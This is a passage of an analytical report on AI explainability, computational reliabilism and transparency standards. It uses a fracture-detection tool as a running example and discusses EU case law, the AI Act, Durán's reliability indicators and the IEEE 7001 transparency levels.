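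This argument is convincing for loans, where Robbins and Rudin recommend much the same thing, though Robbins accepts the trade-off between power and explainability that Rudin disputes. It works less well for images, because recognising a bad reason is much easier than listing all the good ones and programming them. The nurse knows that a letter in the corner is irrelevant, but could not write a program that detects fractures. In his skin cancer example, Robbins argues that neither doctors nor an algorithm should have to explain the classification, because doctors find it hard to put into words what a malignant mole looks like. But a doctor who cannot define a malignant mole can still see that a hospital's label on the photograph is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

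The same example also partly supports Robbins. Some skin-cancer algorithms perform poorly on patients with dark skin. This can happen even if the algorithm does not treat skin colour as a consideration, because it may be worse at recognising cancer on darker skin. Test results for different groups of patients would reveal the problem, but an explanation of a single output would not.

Cheon replies to Robbins by weakening the principle of explicability. He treats it as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it, and limits it to morally significant uses, which excludes spam filters and game-playing programs. In morally significant uses, accuracy, speed, privacy or fairness can still outweigh it. Cheon accepts that prioritizing accuracy can be justified in medical diagnosis, where mistakes have severe consequences. By that standard, a clinic might permissibly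 use a fracture-detection tool that gives no reasons if it were clearly more accurate than one that does.

Other critics accept that explanations matter in medicine but deny that they need a separate principle. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2022), derive the duty to explain from the four established principles of medical ethics. The critics argue that if explicability matters only because it serves these principles, it is a means to them and adds nothing to them.

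Defenders of a fifth principle can answer that this sets the bar too high. The four-principle approach originally offered mid-level principles that people with rival moral theories could accept and use to guide practice, and it did not claim to reach the foundations of morality. Explicability can also be a mid-level principle. Any plausible moral theory implies that professionals must understand what they work with to answer for the harm it causes, and that using a tool one knows one cannot understand is reckless. The other principles also depend on explicability, as Floridi and Cowls argued. A hospital that does not know how its model treats asthmatic patients cannot judge whether the model is harmful or unjust. In bioethics, Joseph DeMarco has already proposed a fifth principle that supports the others in this way, the "mutuality principle", which concerns how the other four should support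 one another when they conflict.

This is a good defence of having a principle, but it leaves open what the principle requires. Clinicians with operational understanding of a tool do, in one sense, know what they are working with, and nobody would call them reckless. Showing that they also need reasons for every output takes a further argument. Some critics also suspect a double standard, because doctors often cannot explain their own judgements either.

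### What the law gives affected persons

Robbins holds that the user should receive the explanation, while European law gives that right to the affected person, mainly so that they can contest the result. Robbins argues that a rejected borrower who is told that their debts were too high for their income cannot judge whether the ratio justified the rejection, and so gains no control over the decision. Cheon objects that control is only one purpose of explanation, and that a borrower can need an explanation even if it is not enough on its own.

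In the leading case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. When CK tried to enforce that judgment, a Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that the firm should disclose, among other things, its mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The court then asked the EU's highest court for guidance.

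In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the system's complexity does not excuse the firm from it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

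The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A firm that gives a plausible explanation based on a separate, simplified model might therefore not comply, although the Court of Justice of the European Union did not discuss such methods. The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A firm that wants to withhold information must submit it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as an Austrian provision did.

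The GDPR right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

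It is not entirely clear when people can begin to invoke Article 86. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced this delay and entered into force on 27 July 2026, before the general date. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the high-risk requirements, so the general date appears to apply to it. But it concerns only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, and an organisation may argue that this classification has no legal effect until December 2027.

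The patient with the swollen wrist would probably benefit from neither law. Under the GDPR, the nurse's involvement means that the decision is not solely automated. The patient's best argument would rest on an earlier Court of Justice judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), which held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. If the nurse sends everyone home whenever the tool displays "no fracture detected", a patient could try to extend that reasoning to the clinic. Article 86 probably does not help either, because it covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and a fracture tool would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, under the Act's rules for regulated products. Those rules, which include the Article 13 duty to supply instructions, apply from 2 August 2028.

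## The view that proven reliability is enough

A patient who cannot get an explanation may still have good reason to accept the result. If the fracture tool is right about nearly every wrist like this one, that alone is reason enough for the nurse and the patient to believe "no fracture detected", much as people believe a thermometer without knowing how it works. Computational reliabilism turns this idea into a theory of when belief in a computer's output is justified.

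### The theory as first stated

The theory is a branch of process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on a table in daylight is justified in believing the cup is there, even if they know nothing about the retina. Goldman's own example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but if a faulty machine makes a good cup by luck, there is no reason to expect a second.

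Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations to answer a sceptical argument. They read Humphreys's definition of opacity as a claim about justification. On their reading, the relevant elements of a computation are the steps of an argument for its result, and the computation is opaque to anyone who cannot access and check all the steps. Most scientific simulations are opaque to everyone in this sense. If checking each step were the only way to justify a result, scientists would not be justified in believing their own simulations.

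Their definition removes that requirement. If a person S believes a proposition p at a time t as a result of m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p at t. Applied to the clinic, S is the nurse, p is "this wrist is broken" and m is the fracture tool. Each part of the definition matters:

- The proposition p has to be something that can be true or false. It can concern one result or be general, such as "the results are accurate for their intended use".
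- The time t allows justification to lapse. A nurse may be justified in March but not in June, if a software update in May made the tool worse.
- The belief has to result from m. The definition does not cover a nurse who ignores the tool and guesses.
- The process m has to be reliable, which means that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Occasional errors do not disqualify it.

The definition doesn't require S to know how m works, or even that m is reliable. Suppose the nurse downloads a fracture tool that nobody has tested, and it happens to be highly reliable. The nurse's beliefs would then count as justified, although most people would call the nurse reckless.

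Durán and Formanek partly correct for this by adding a second step. A researcher can know something simply by relying on a reliable simulation, but a researcher who claims that a particular method of checking simulations is reliable has to give reasons for the claim. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. If the random-number generator that places the first residents does not produce random numbers, nobody should believe the results, however good the rest of the program is. The simulation's reliability therefore depends on a chain of other reliable processes, and they admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

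### Justification from inside and outside the algorithm

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts two ways of justifying belief in an output. The first is internal to the algorithm. It requires that someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached the output, and that the person who believes the output has reason to think the algorithm really reached it that way. For example, the LIME method might show that a program diagnosed flu because the patient had a headache and was sneezing, and that the absence of fatigue counted against the diagnosis. Durán calls this approach "transparency", but it is closer to explainability as defined here.

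The other way to justify belief in an output is external: a person is justified in believing it if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. Durán uses "algorithmic system" to mean the program together with the people and practices around it. Such a system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time and its makers and users have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in accordance with certain "reliability indicators".

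This definition is stronger than the 2018 one because it replaces "if" with "if and only if", which makes reliability necessary for justification as well as sufficient. Taken literally, it is too strong, because a nurse who can plainly see a broken bone is justified in believing a diagnosis of a fracture even from an unreliable tool. The definition makes better sense if it covers only people who have no evidence except the tool's output.

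Durán also stresses that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not a track record. A short record in particular can mislead. For example, a tool that reads 80% of X-rays correctly has about a one in nine chance of getting its first ten right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the internal approach cannot succeed by itself. Suppose algorithm A classifies skin cancers, and a second program, P, explains A's outputs in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour. P gives the doctor an appealing heat map or decision tree, but the doctor has no reason yet to believe that it represents what happens inside A. P may be as opaque as A, and may leave out variables that matter. To be sure that P explains A correctly, the doctor would need a third program to explain P, and so on.

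The regress is a real difficulty for post hoc explanations, but less damaging than has been claimed. A model simple enough to read, as Rudin recommends, doesn't need P. Engineers can also test a separate explanation without opening P, for example by covering the line on the X-ray and seeing whether the score falls as the explanation implies. If P passes many such tests, a reliabilist especially should accept it, since P would then be a reliable process whose inner steps nobody needs to follow. Computational reliabilism also has an unresolved regress of its own.

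### Three types of reliability indicator

A system's reliability is a propensity, which nobody can observe directly, so people have to look for signs of it. Durán groups these signs, or reliability indicators, into three types: technical performance, computer-based scientific practice and the social construction of reliability.

Technical performance covers how developers collect data and build, test and maintain the system, as well as its error rates and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Much of this is ordinary engineering. Developers verify a program by checking that it correctly carries out the mathematics they intended, and validate it by comparing its results with real-world outcomes. Validating the fracture tool would mean comparing its readings with later scans that settle whether the bone was broken.

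Developers can also build several different models and see whether they agree, which is called robustness analysis. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that divided the population into groups linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, which is a reason to believe that date. The second put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher because it assumed that everyone in a group mixes evenly, so the comparison also shows which assumption affects that estimate.

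Past failures also help in judging whether a new system is reliable. Inadequately tested software in the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients overdoses. The machine's error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from harming anyone. Competent programmers now avoid these mistakes, and finding them in a new medical device would be evidence that it is unreliable.

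Computer-based scientific practice concerns how well a system's developers built the concepts and knowledge of the relevant field into it. At the clinic, this means asking whether the radiologists who labelled the training images agreed on what counts as a fracture, and whether those images showed the kinds of injuries the clinic sees. Durán notes that such choices can make a system only locally reliable, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to what local doctors considered best.

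The social construction of reliability is the process by which scientists, professionals and the public accept or reject a system through debate, replication and independent testing. This process can involve more than approval. In Durán's main example, researchers found through debate where a system's output did not apply. A drug-discovery system called BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis medicine, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles. The team that had used the system accepted that some patients, especially those with weak immune systems, needed more caution. Further laboratory tests supported the original finding.

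*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses fracture detection as one of its examples of all three types. It also treats reliability as relative to a task, such as finding broken wrists. Its main innovation is to apply the theory to a person and a system working together. A patient is justified in believing the joint verdict of nurse and tool if the two, following a fixed procedure, form a reliable process. Their joint reliability is closer to what the patient needs to know, because an untrained nurse may make poor decisions even with a good tool.

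One indicator of a reliable team is complementarity, which means that the team makes fewer errors than either member would alone. If the tool misreads five X-rays in a hundred and the nurse misreads ten, the team achieves complementarity only if it misreads fewer than five. Ferrario and colleagues do not treat complementarity as necessary for reliability, since no team can make fewer errors than a perfect tool. It is also not sufficient, because two very poor readers can do better together than alone and still be poor.

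The theory gives little guidance on how to combine the indicators. Durán says that their importance varies with the context, that they may conflict, and that he has no complete account of how to weigh them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, add that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few available can have too much influence on the verdict, a problem they call "the tyranny of the few". Two clinics could study the same fracture tool, one impressed by its error rate and the other worried by the lack of independent tests, and the theory would not settle which is right.

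### The network that sorted faces

Durán's test case is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They collected more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the others showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network learned to label each face "criminal" or "non-criminal" from features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

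Strictly, this score means that if someone picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would give the criminal's photograph the higher "criminal" rating about 95 times in 100. Durán takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. The result looks impressive on either reading.

Wu and Zhang also checked whether the network had merely memorised its examples. When they assigned the two labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. The original labels therefore corresponded to something in the photographs, but the check could not show what. If people in one group had smiled more often when the pictures were taken, a network that detected smiles would also have passed.

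Durán argues that a judge would be wrong to believe the network, even though a simple version of reliabilism could now justify doing so. Accurate predictions can come from a false theory, such as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. Developers can also raise a score through their choice of data and settings. Most importantly, what counts as criminal depends on laws, social conditions and disputed theories of why people offend, and the network had no connection to research on these subjects. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He considers the network unreliable because, despite some good technical indicators, it lacked those of scientific practice.

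He adds that looking inside the network would not have helped, because knowing which facial features produced a label is no reason to believe the label. This is true, but knowing the features can be a reason to disbelieve the label, as when the judge in Robbins's example learns that it rests on skin colour. Durán mentions in a footnote that a defender of post hoc explanations could make a similar point.

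Few people would dispute Durán's verdict on the network, but it is less clear that reliabilism supports it. He defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time, and a lack of criminology does not by itself make any output false. The verdict depends on whether the indicators are evidence of reliability or part of its definition. If they are only evidence, their absence leaves people without good reason to think the network reliable, but does not show that it is unreliable. If they are part of the definition, the network is unreliable, but only because reliability now includes a fit with scientific knowledge, which someone has to understand in order to judge.

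Durán's own writings are inconsistent. Ferrario and colleagues describe the indicators as defeasible evidence, whereas Durán's chapter treats good technical performance and scientific practice as necessary for justification. The chapter also treats the network as unreliable, but Durán and Pozzi write that it "can be deemed reliable" because of its accuracy. They still say nobody should trust it, because a judge who sentenced people on the basis of their faces would violate their rights.

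Reliabilists have a simpler reply, which is that the network's reliability depends on the range of cases. Suppose that the network did classify 95% of each group correctly, and that the police used it on 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 were criminals. It would correctly flag 95 of the criminals, but also 495 of the 9,900 innocent people, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. In Wu and Zhang's collection, where nearly 40% of the photographs came from the criminal group, the figure would have been more than 90%. The belief that a flagged member of the public is a criminal would therefore usually be false, and reliabilists can show this without any theory of crime.

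This reply does not cover every use. Among suspects the police have already arrested, criminals may be common enough for most of the flags to be correct. But the label would still be misleading. The photographs in the "criminal" group showed people the police sought or courts had convicted, so at best the network predicts what police and courts do, including their mistakes and prejudices. To notice this, someone has to know how the photographs were labelled and what crime is.

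Someone must therefore understand what the outputs refer to and how to tell whether they are right. This differs from the understanding that defenders of explainability want for users. One competent person can acquire it before the system goes into use, without following the network's inner steps. For the fracture tool this is fairly easy, because doctors largely agree on what a fracture is and can often settle a doubtful case with a scan. The tool may contain no theory of bones, just as the face network contained no theory of crime. But Durán accepts that such a system can provide justification if experts later assess its outputs against the knowledge in their field, and radiologists can do that.

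### Whether trust requires an explanation

A reliabilist might accept that justified belief does not require explanations and still think that trust does. Philosophers debated this in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025. In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but argues that those kinds are not appropriate for AI and that the appropriate kinds do not require it. Baron concludes that explainability is unnecessary for any trust in AI that matters.

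The survey by Durán and Pozzi helps to show why someone might divide trust in this way. On affective accounts, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill. On normative accounts, it means holding that they ought to do what one has entrusted to them, so that one can blame them if they fail. Neither attitude makes much sense towards a fracture tool. On rational-choice accounts, trust is only a judgement that the other party will probably perform as expected, and a nurse who has seen good test results can make that judgement about the tool without an explanation. Critics reply that this is mere reliance. If they are right, Baron's conclusion may still hold for reliance, which is what matters to the nurse in practice.

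Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have "a sound inductive basis", while Fan holds that such systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

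Baron has the stronger argument against the claim that opacity disqualifies a system regardless of the evidence. People appropriately rely on many things that are opaque to them, including their own eyes. But even on Baron's view, opacity would matter if it prevented anyone from telling when a good record will stop holding, because the record would then be an unsound basis for inferring future reliability. The philosopher of science Eamon Duede argues that opacity has this effect.

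### A past record and new conditions

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He denies that past success alone can justify this reliance, and calls such reasoning "brute induction". Deep learning's overall record is of little use because nobody knows how many failed models researchers have discarded. A particular model's record is more informative. Developers usually set aside some data during training and test the finished model on it. A high score is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar data, but the data in clinics and laboratories is not always similar.

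Duede gives two reasons why the score may not hold outside the test. Training can produce many models that score equally well on the test data but behave differently in use. In some fields, unusual cases are also so varied, and together so common, that even a large test set will miss many of them. Researchers could deal with both problems if they could see what a model had learned, but its opacity usually prevents this. Duede concludes only that the score alone does not justify believing that such models are reliable, not that they are unreliable.

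Suppose two fracture-detection tools each read 95% of the test X-rays correctly. One responds to breaks in the bone, while the other responds partly to a faint pattern that one hospital's X-ray machine leaves on images, because that hospital treated most of the serious injuries. A clinic cannot tell the tools apart by their scores, but when it buys a new X-ray machine, the second tool starts to miss fractures.

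The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a real case in which a good record did not carry over to new conditions. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes how engineers reused a navigation module that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the module had reserved for it. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

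A defender of computational reliabilism can answer that the theory never depended on brute induction. A score on test data is only one indicator of reliability, and engineers who had followed good practice would have checked whether the old module suited the new rocket. The theory also requires that a system be reliable, while Duede asks what justifies believing that it is. A nurse could therefore be justified in believing that a wrist is broken without being able to show that the tool is reliable.

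This distinction protects the definition but doesn't help the clinic much. Before buying the tool, the manager has to decide whether it is reliable, and Duede says the record alone cannot justify that belief. More testing can help a lot, since trying both fracture tools at a second hospital would have exposed the bad one. But testers can only try the conditions they think of, and small tests establish little. A tool that finds all 100 fractures in a test could still miss 3% of similar fractures, because a tool with that miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Its miss rate for other kinds of fractures could be higher.

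Humphreys raised a different worry about track records, which Durán discusses. Some errors are too rare to affect a system's rate of success but so serious that they undermine confidence in it. A face-recognition program with an excellent record, for example, might place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys thinks that a single error like this can be reason to stop considering the program reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, incorrect or inadequate, so people should look for the defective indicator and may have to suspend or revise their assessment of the system. This is sensible advice after an accident, but the assessment also has to take account of how serious each error is, because an error rate that counts a missed hip fracture and a needless referral as one error each is a poor summary of a tool.

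### Which cases to count

Any statement of reliability refers to a class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Epistemologists call the resulting difficulty the generality problem. Suppose that a hospital tests the fracture tool on 1,000 X-rays:

| X-rays | Number | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' wrists | 700 | 14 | 98% |
| Adults' hands | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| Children's wrists and hands | 100 | 16 | 84% |
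| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A child now comes in with an injured hand. The tool is 95% reliable on X-rays in general and 84% reliable on children's. If 20 of the children's X-rays showed hands, and the tool misread 6 of those, it is 70% reliable on children's hands. All three figures apply to this child, so whether the nurse is justified in believing the output seems to depend on which figure one picks.

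Using the narrowest class has two drawbacks. Narrow classes contain few cases, so their figures are uncertain. With 14 correct readings out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 86%. One can also always narrow the class further, for example to left-handed children with injured thumbs, until it contains only the current patient. The tool's reliability is then either 100% or 0%, and calling it reliable means only that it is right about this patient.

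Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that reliabilists need a way to determine the range over which to measure reliability. Ferrario and colleagues take a step towards this by tying reliability to a task and asking for separate results for relevant groups, because a good overall figure can hide failures in some of them. Their approach rules out using the 95% figure for a child, but it does not fully define the task, which could be "finding fractures" or "finding fractures in children's hands".

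In practice, people choose the class by asking which differences between cases affect the errors. Age does, because the growing areas in children's bones can look like breaks, but the colour of the patient's coat does not. A clinic can learn some of this from statistics alone by splitting the results in many ways, but trying every split would take an enormous number of X-rays. Medical knowledge reduces the number of splits worth trying. The generality problem therefore does not refute reliabilism, but it shows that a reliability figure is of little use to a nurse who does not know which patients it covers. A nurse who does know this already has part of an operational understanding of the tool.

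### Reliable outputs and justified actions

Even a perfect answer to these problems would only establish what the nurse may believe. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a doctor is morally justified in giving a treatment only with reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient, but that such knowledge is not enough. The doctor still has to deliberate about what to do. They say that reliability does not settle questions of professional responsibility, expertise and the patient's autonomy, among others. They also note that a reliable algorithm can have bad effects, for instance if a health service hands decisions over to it and stops training its staff properly.

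The nurse at the clinic may be justified in believing that a wrist is not broken and still have good reason to refer the patient to a hospital. The patient might live alone, far from any doctor, and be unable to come back if the pain gets worse. In another case, the tool may correctly detect a break, but the patient may decline to go to the hospital after hearing the risks.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and focus on the gap between the two kinds of justification. That gap is not always easy to locate. Somebody at the manufacturer chose the fracture tool's threshold of 0.60. A lower threshold would catch more fractures but send more healthy people to hospital. The message "no fracture detected" therefore contains a judgement about how many missed fractures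 are acceptable, although it looks like a statement of fact. Neither the nurse nor the patient took part in making that judgement. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma again describe computational reliabilism as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* makes the moral objection more general. It argues that people who use machine learning have mostly adopted reliabilism without noticing, which explains why they accept models that nobody can interpret. The usual demand for explainability may therefore be misplaced if it treats not knowing how a model works as the main problem. High-stakes uses lack moral justification, and organisations have to provide it through robust human processes around the model's outputs, which the paper calls a moral "wrapper".

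The test results above show why a reliable tool may need such a wrapper. Children accounted for a tenth of the X-rays but nearly a third of the errors. The overall figure of 95% is correct, and the nurse may know how much worse the tool is with children, but that isn't enough to decide whether it is fair to use it on them. The clinic could require a doctor to review every child's X-ray, name someone responsible for missed fractures, and tell parents how to ask for a second opinion. None of these measures would make the tool more accurate or require anyone to explain its outputs.

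A reliabilist can accept all of this, because the theory is meant to justify only beliefs, not actions. But then proven reliability is enough for less than its defenders sometimes suggest. It can entitle the nurse to believe what the tool displays about a patient if others have tested the tool on patients of that kind. People must still decide separately whether the clinic should act on that belief, and on whose behalf, and they remain responsible for that decision.

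## The view that users need to know what a system can and cannot do: transparency

A manager who has bought a reliable fracture tool still has to tell the nurse which patients to use it on, how much to trust it and what to do when its output looks wrong. Many people who write rules for AI think users mainly need practical information of this kind. On this view, operational understanding is enough, provided the nurse gets honest, usable information about what the tool can and cannot do.

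### Operational understanding of everyday tools

The case for this view starts with ordinary equipment such as the pulse oximeter, which nurses clip to a patient's finger to measure the oxygen in the blood. The device shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Few nurses could reproduce the calculation, but they need to know that cold fingers and nail varnish can spoil the reading, that the device can overestimate oxygen in patients with dark skin, and that it can show a normal figure for someone with carbon monoxide poisoning. Knowing these limits matters more to a nurse's work than understanding the optics.

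The example suggests what operational understanding should include. Someone with a tool in front of them has to decide whether to use it on this case, how much weight to give the output, whether to check it, and what to do if it turns out to be wrong. For these decisions they need to know:

- what the tool is for
- the conditions in which someone has tested it
- how often it errs, and in which direction
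- its known failures
- how to check an output
- who answers for it

Knowing how the tool works inside is useful to the user only when it helps with one of these.

Research on explanation gives this view some support. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) separates information about how a system works from information about how well it works, which covers its performance, risks and limitations. It cites interviews in which people with various roles around AI systems asked for explanations of particular outputs and for an account of a system's biases, assumptions and limits. The interviewees also stressed the value of unusual cases for showing where those limits lie. The amount of detail a person needs depends on their goals. For example, an elderly person with a domestic robot needs to know less about it than the agency that certifies such robots.

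The comparison with everyday tools has a weakness. Engineers know that an oximeter fails on cold fingers because little blood reaches them, so they can predict that it will also fail on a patient in shock. Often nobody knows why a neural network fails on one group of images, so nobody can confidently predict which other groups it will fail on. The list of known failures for an AI tool therefore depends more on testing and is more likely to be incomplete.

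### A disclosure for the fracture tool

For the fracture tool, a disclosure with all six items could fit on two sides of paper:

- Purpose: the tool looks for broken bones in X-rays of wrists and hands. It does not look for dislocations, torn ligaments or objects under the skin.
- Testing: the manufacturer trained the tool on adults. A hospital then tested it on 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 showed children. Nobody has tested it on images from portable X-ray machines.
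- Errors: see the table.
- Known failures: the tool often misses small breaks in the hand. It can mistake the growing areas in children's bones for breaks, and a marker near the bone can raise its score.
- Checks: if pressing on the bone hurts, take a second X-ray from another angle or refer the patient, whatever the tool displays.
- Responsibility: the manufacturer answers for faults in the tool, and the clinic's lead doctor for how staff use it. Report every missed fracture to both.

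The table uses the same hospital test as before, with the 50 errors now divided into missed fractures and false alarms:

| X-rays | Number | With a fracture | Fractures missed | False alarms | Fracture present after "no fracture detected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' wrists | 700 | 140 | 8 | 6 | 1 in 70 |
| Adults' hands | 200 | 50 | 14 | 6 | 1 in 11 |
| Children's wrists and hands | 100 | 30 | 9 | 7 | 1 in 8 |

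The last column is the most useful to a nurse about to send a patient home. For adults' wrists, the tool displayed "no fracture detected" 562 times and was wrong 8 times, so about one in 70 patients with that result had a fracture. For children, it was one in eight. A nurse might reasonably accept the risk for an adult who can return if the pain persists, but not the risk for a child.

These figures hold only where fractures are about as common as they were in the test. At a clinic that sees worse injuries, 40% of adult wrists might be broken instead of 20%. Even if the tool missed the same share of fractures and wrongly flagged the same share of unbroken wrists, about one patient in 27 with a "no fracture detected" result would have a fracture. The leaflet therefore has to state how common fractures were in the test, and someone at the clinic has to notice if they are more or less common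 among its own patients.

The nurse cannot tell from the disclosure which of the 70 patients has the missed fracture, but might be able to if the tool gave reasons for each output. Defenders of operational understanding can reply that the leaflet narrows the search to hands, children and painful bones, and that the check on the list works whether or not the tool can give reasons.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

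A leaflet like this one reflects a judgement about how much information is enough. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, has tried to make such judgements measurable. Its standard IEEE 7001 appeared in March 2022. It covers robots, vehicles and software such as medical diagnosis systems, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Members of the group that drafted the standard explain their reasoning in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021).

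The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder, and sets three conditions. The information must be honest, with nothing false or deceptive. It must be relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. And its form and level of detail must be meaningful to the stakeholder. The last condition goes beyond O'Neill's notion of transparency as disclosure. Publishing the fracture tool's weights would not make the tool transparent to the nurse, because the nurse could not make sense of them.

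The draft defines explainability as the extent to which a system's internal state and decision-making are accessible to non-experts. Explainability in this sense is therefore part of transparency, and a good user manual can contribute to it without giving reasons for any single output. This report uses the term more narrowly.

The drafters distinguish five groups of stakeholders: two of non-experts (end users and the wider public, including bystanders) and three of experts (safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses). Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most achievable. Each level requires a property that an assessor can find present or absent. For accident investigators, for example, level 1 requires a device that records the situation around a robot before and during an accident, level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's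 high-level decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log.

For end users, Winfield and colleagues describe the levels for robots and leave level 5 undefined. Winikoff and colleagues summarise all of the levels for systems in general. Applied to the fracture tool, they would allow the nurse to do the following:

| Level | What the system or its maker provides | What the nurse can do that was not possible below this level |
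|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | Follow the output or ignore it |
| **1** | General information about how the system works and, where relevant, its data | Anticipate how the tool will behave, for instance that it may do badly on children because its training images showed adults |
| **2** | The same information in interactive form | Explore situations in advance, such as how the tool handles a blurred image or a plaster cast |
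| **3** | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | Ask what led to the box on this wrist, and reject a bad reason |
| **4** | Answers to "what if?" | Test a suspicion, such as whether the box would remain without the letter in the corner |
| **5** | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Receive a relevant warning without knowing that there was something to ask |

Levels 1 and 2 cover the system in general and correspond roughly to operational understanding, while levels 3 and 4 require explanations of particular behaviour. Despite the numbering, each level includes those below it only for accident investigators, not for end users. A chatbot that answers "why?" and "what if?" could satisfy levels 3 and 4 for end users even if its maker has published no manual.

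The standard does not require every system to reach the highest level, and Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment to set the level for each group. In one of their invented cases, a company designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals and decides that users need only levels 1 and 2, since the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. But according to Winikoff and colleagues, the standard's worked example of a medical diagnosis system gives clinicians levels 1 to 4. The standard's drafters evidently thought operational understanding was not enough for someone in the nurse's position.

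The standard also has a surprising gap for anyone who holds the operational view, because its definition concerns the causes of behaviour, and an error rate is not a cause. Winikoff and colleagues list information on how well a system works among their scoresheet's additions to the standard. They also find nothing in the diagnosis example about how clinicians could know that an answer to "why?" gives the real reason. A fracture tool could therefore meet levels 1 to 4 for its users without anyone telling the nurse that it misses nearly a third of children's fractures. Safety certifiers would be better informed, because their scale starts with evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system.

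The standard also serves patients poorly. It has no separate group for affected persons, so the patient with the swollen wrist would presumably count as a member of the public. At level 1 for that group, the system has to identify itself as autonomous, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. None of this would help the patient dispute the result.

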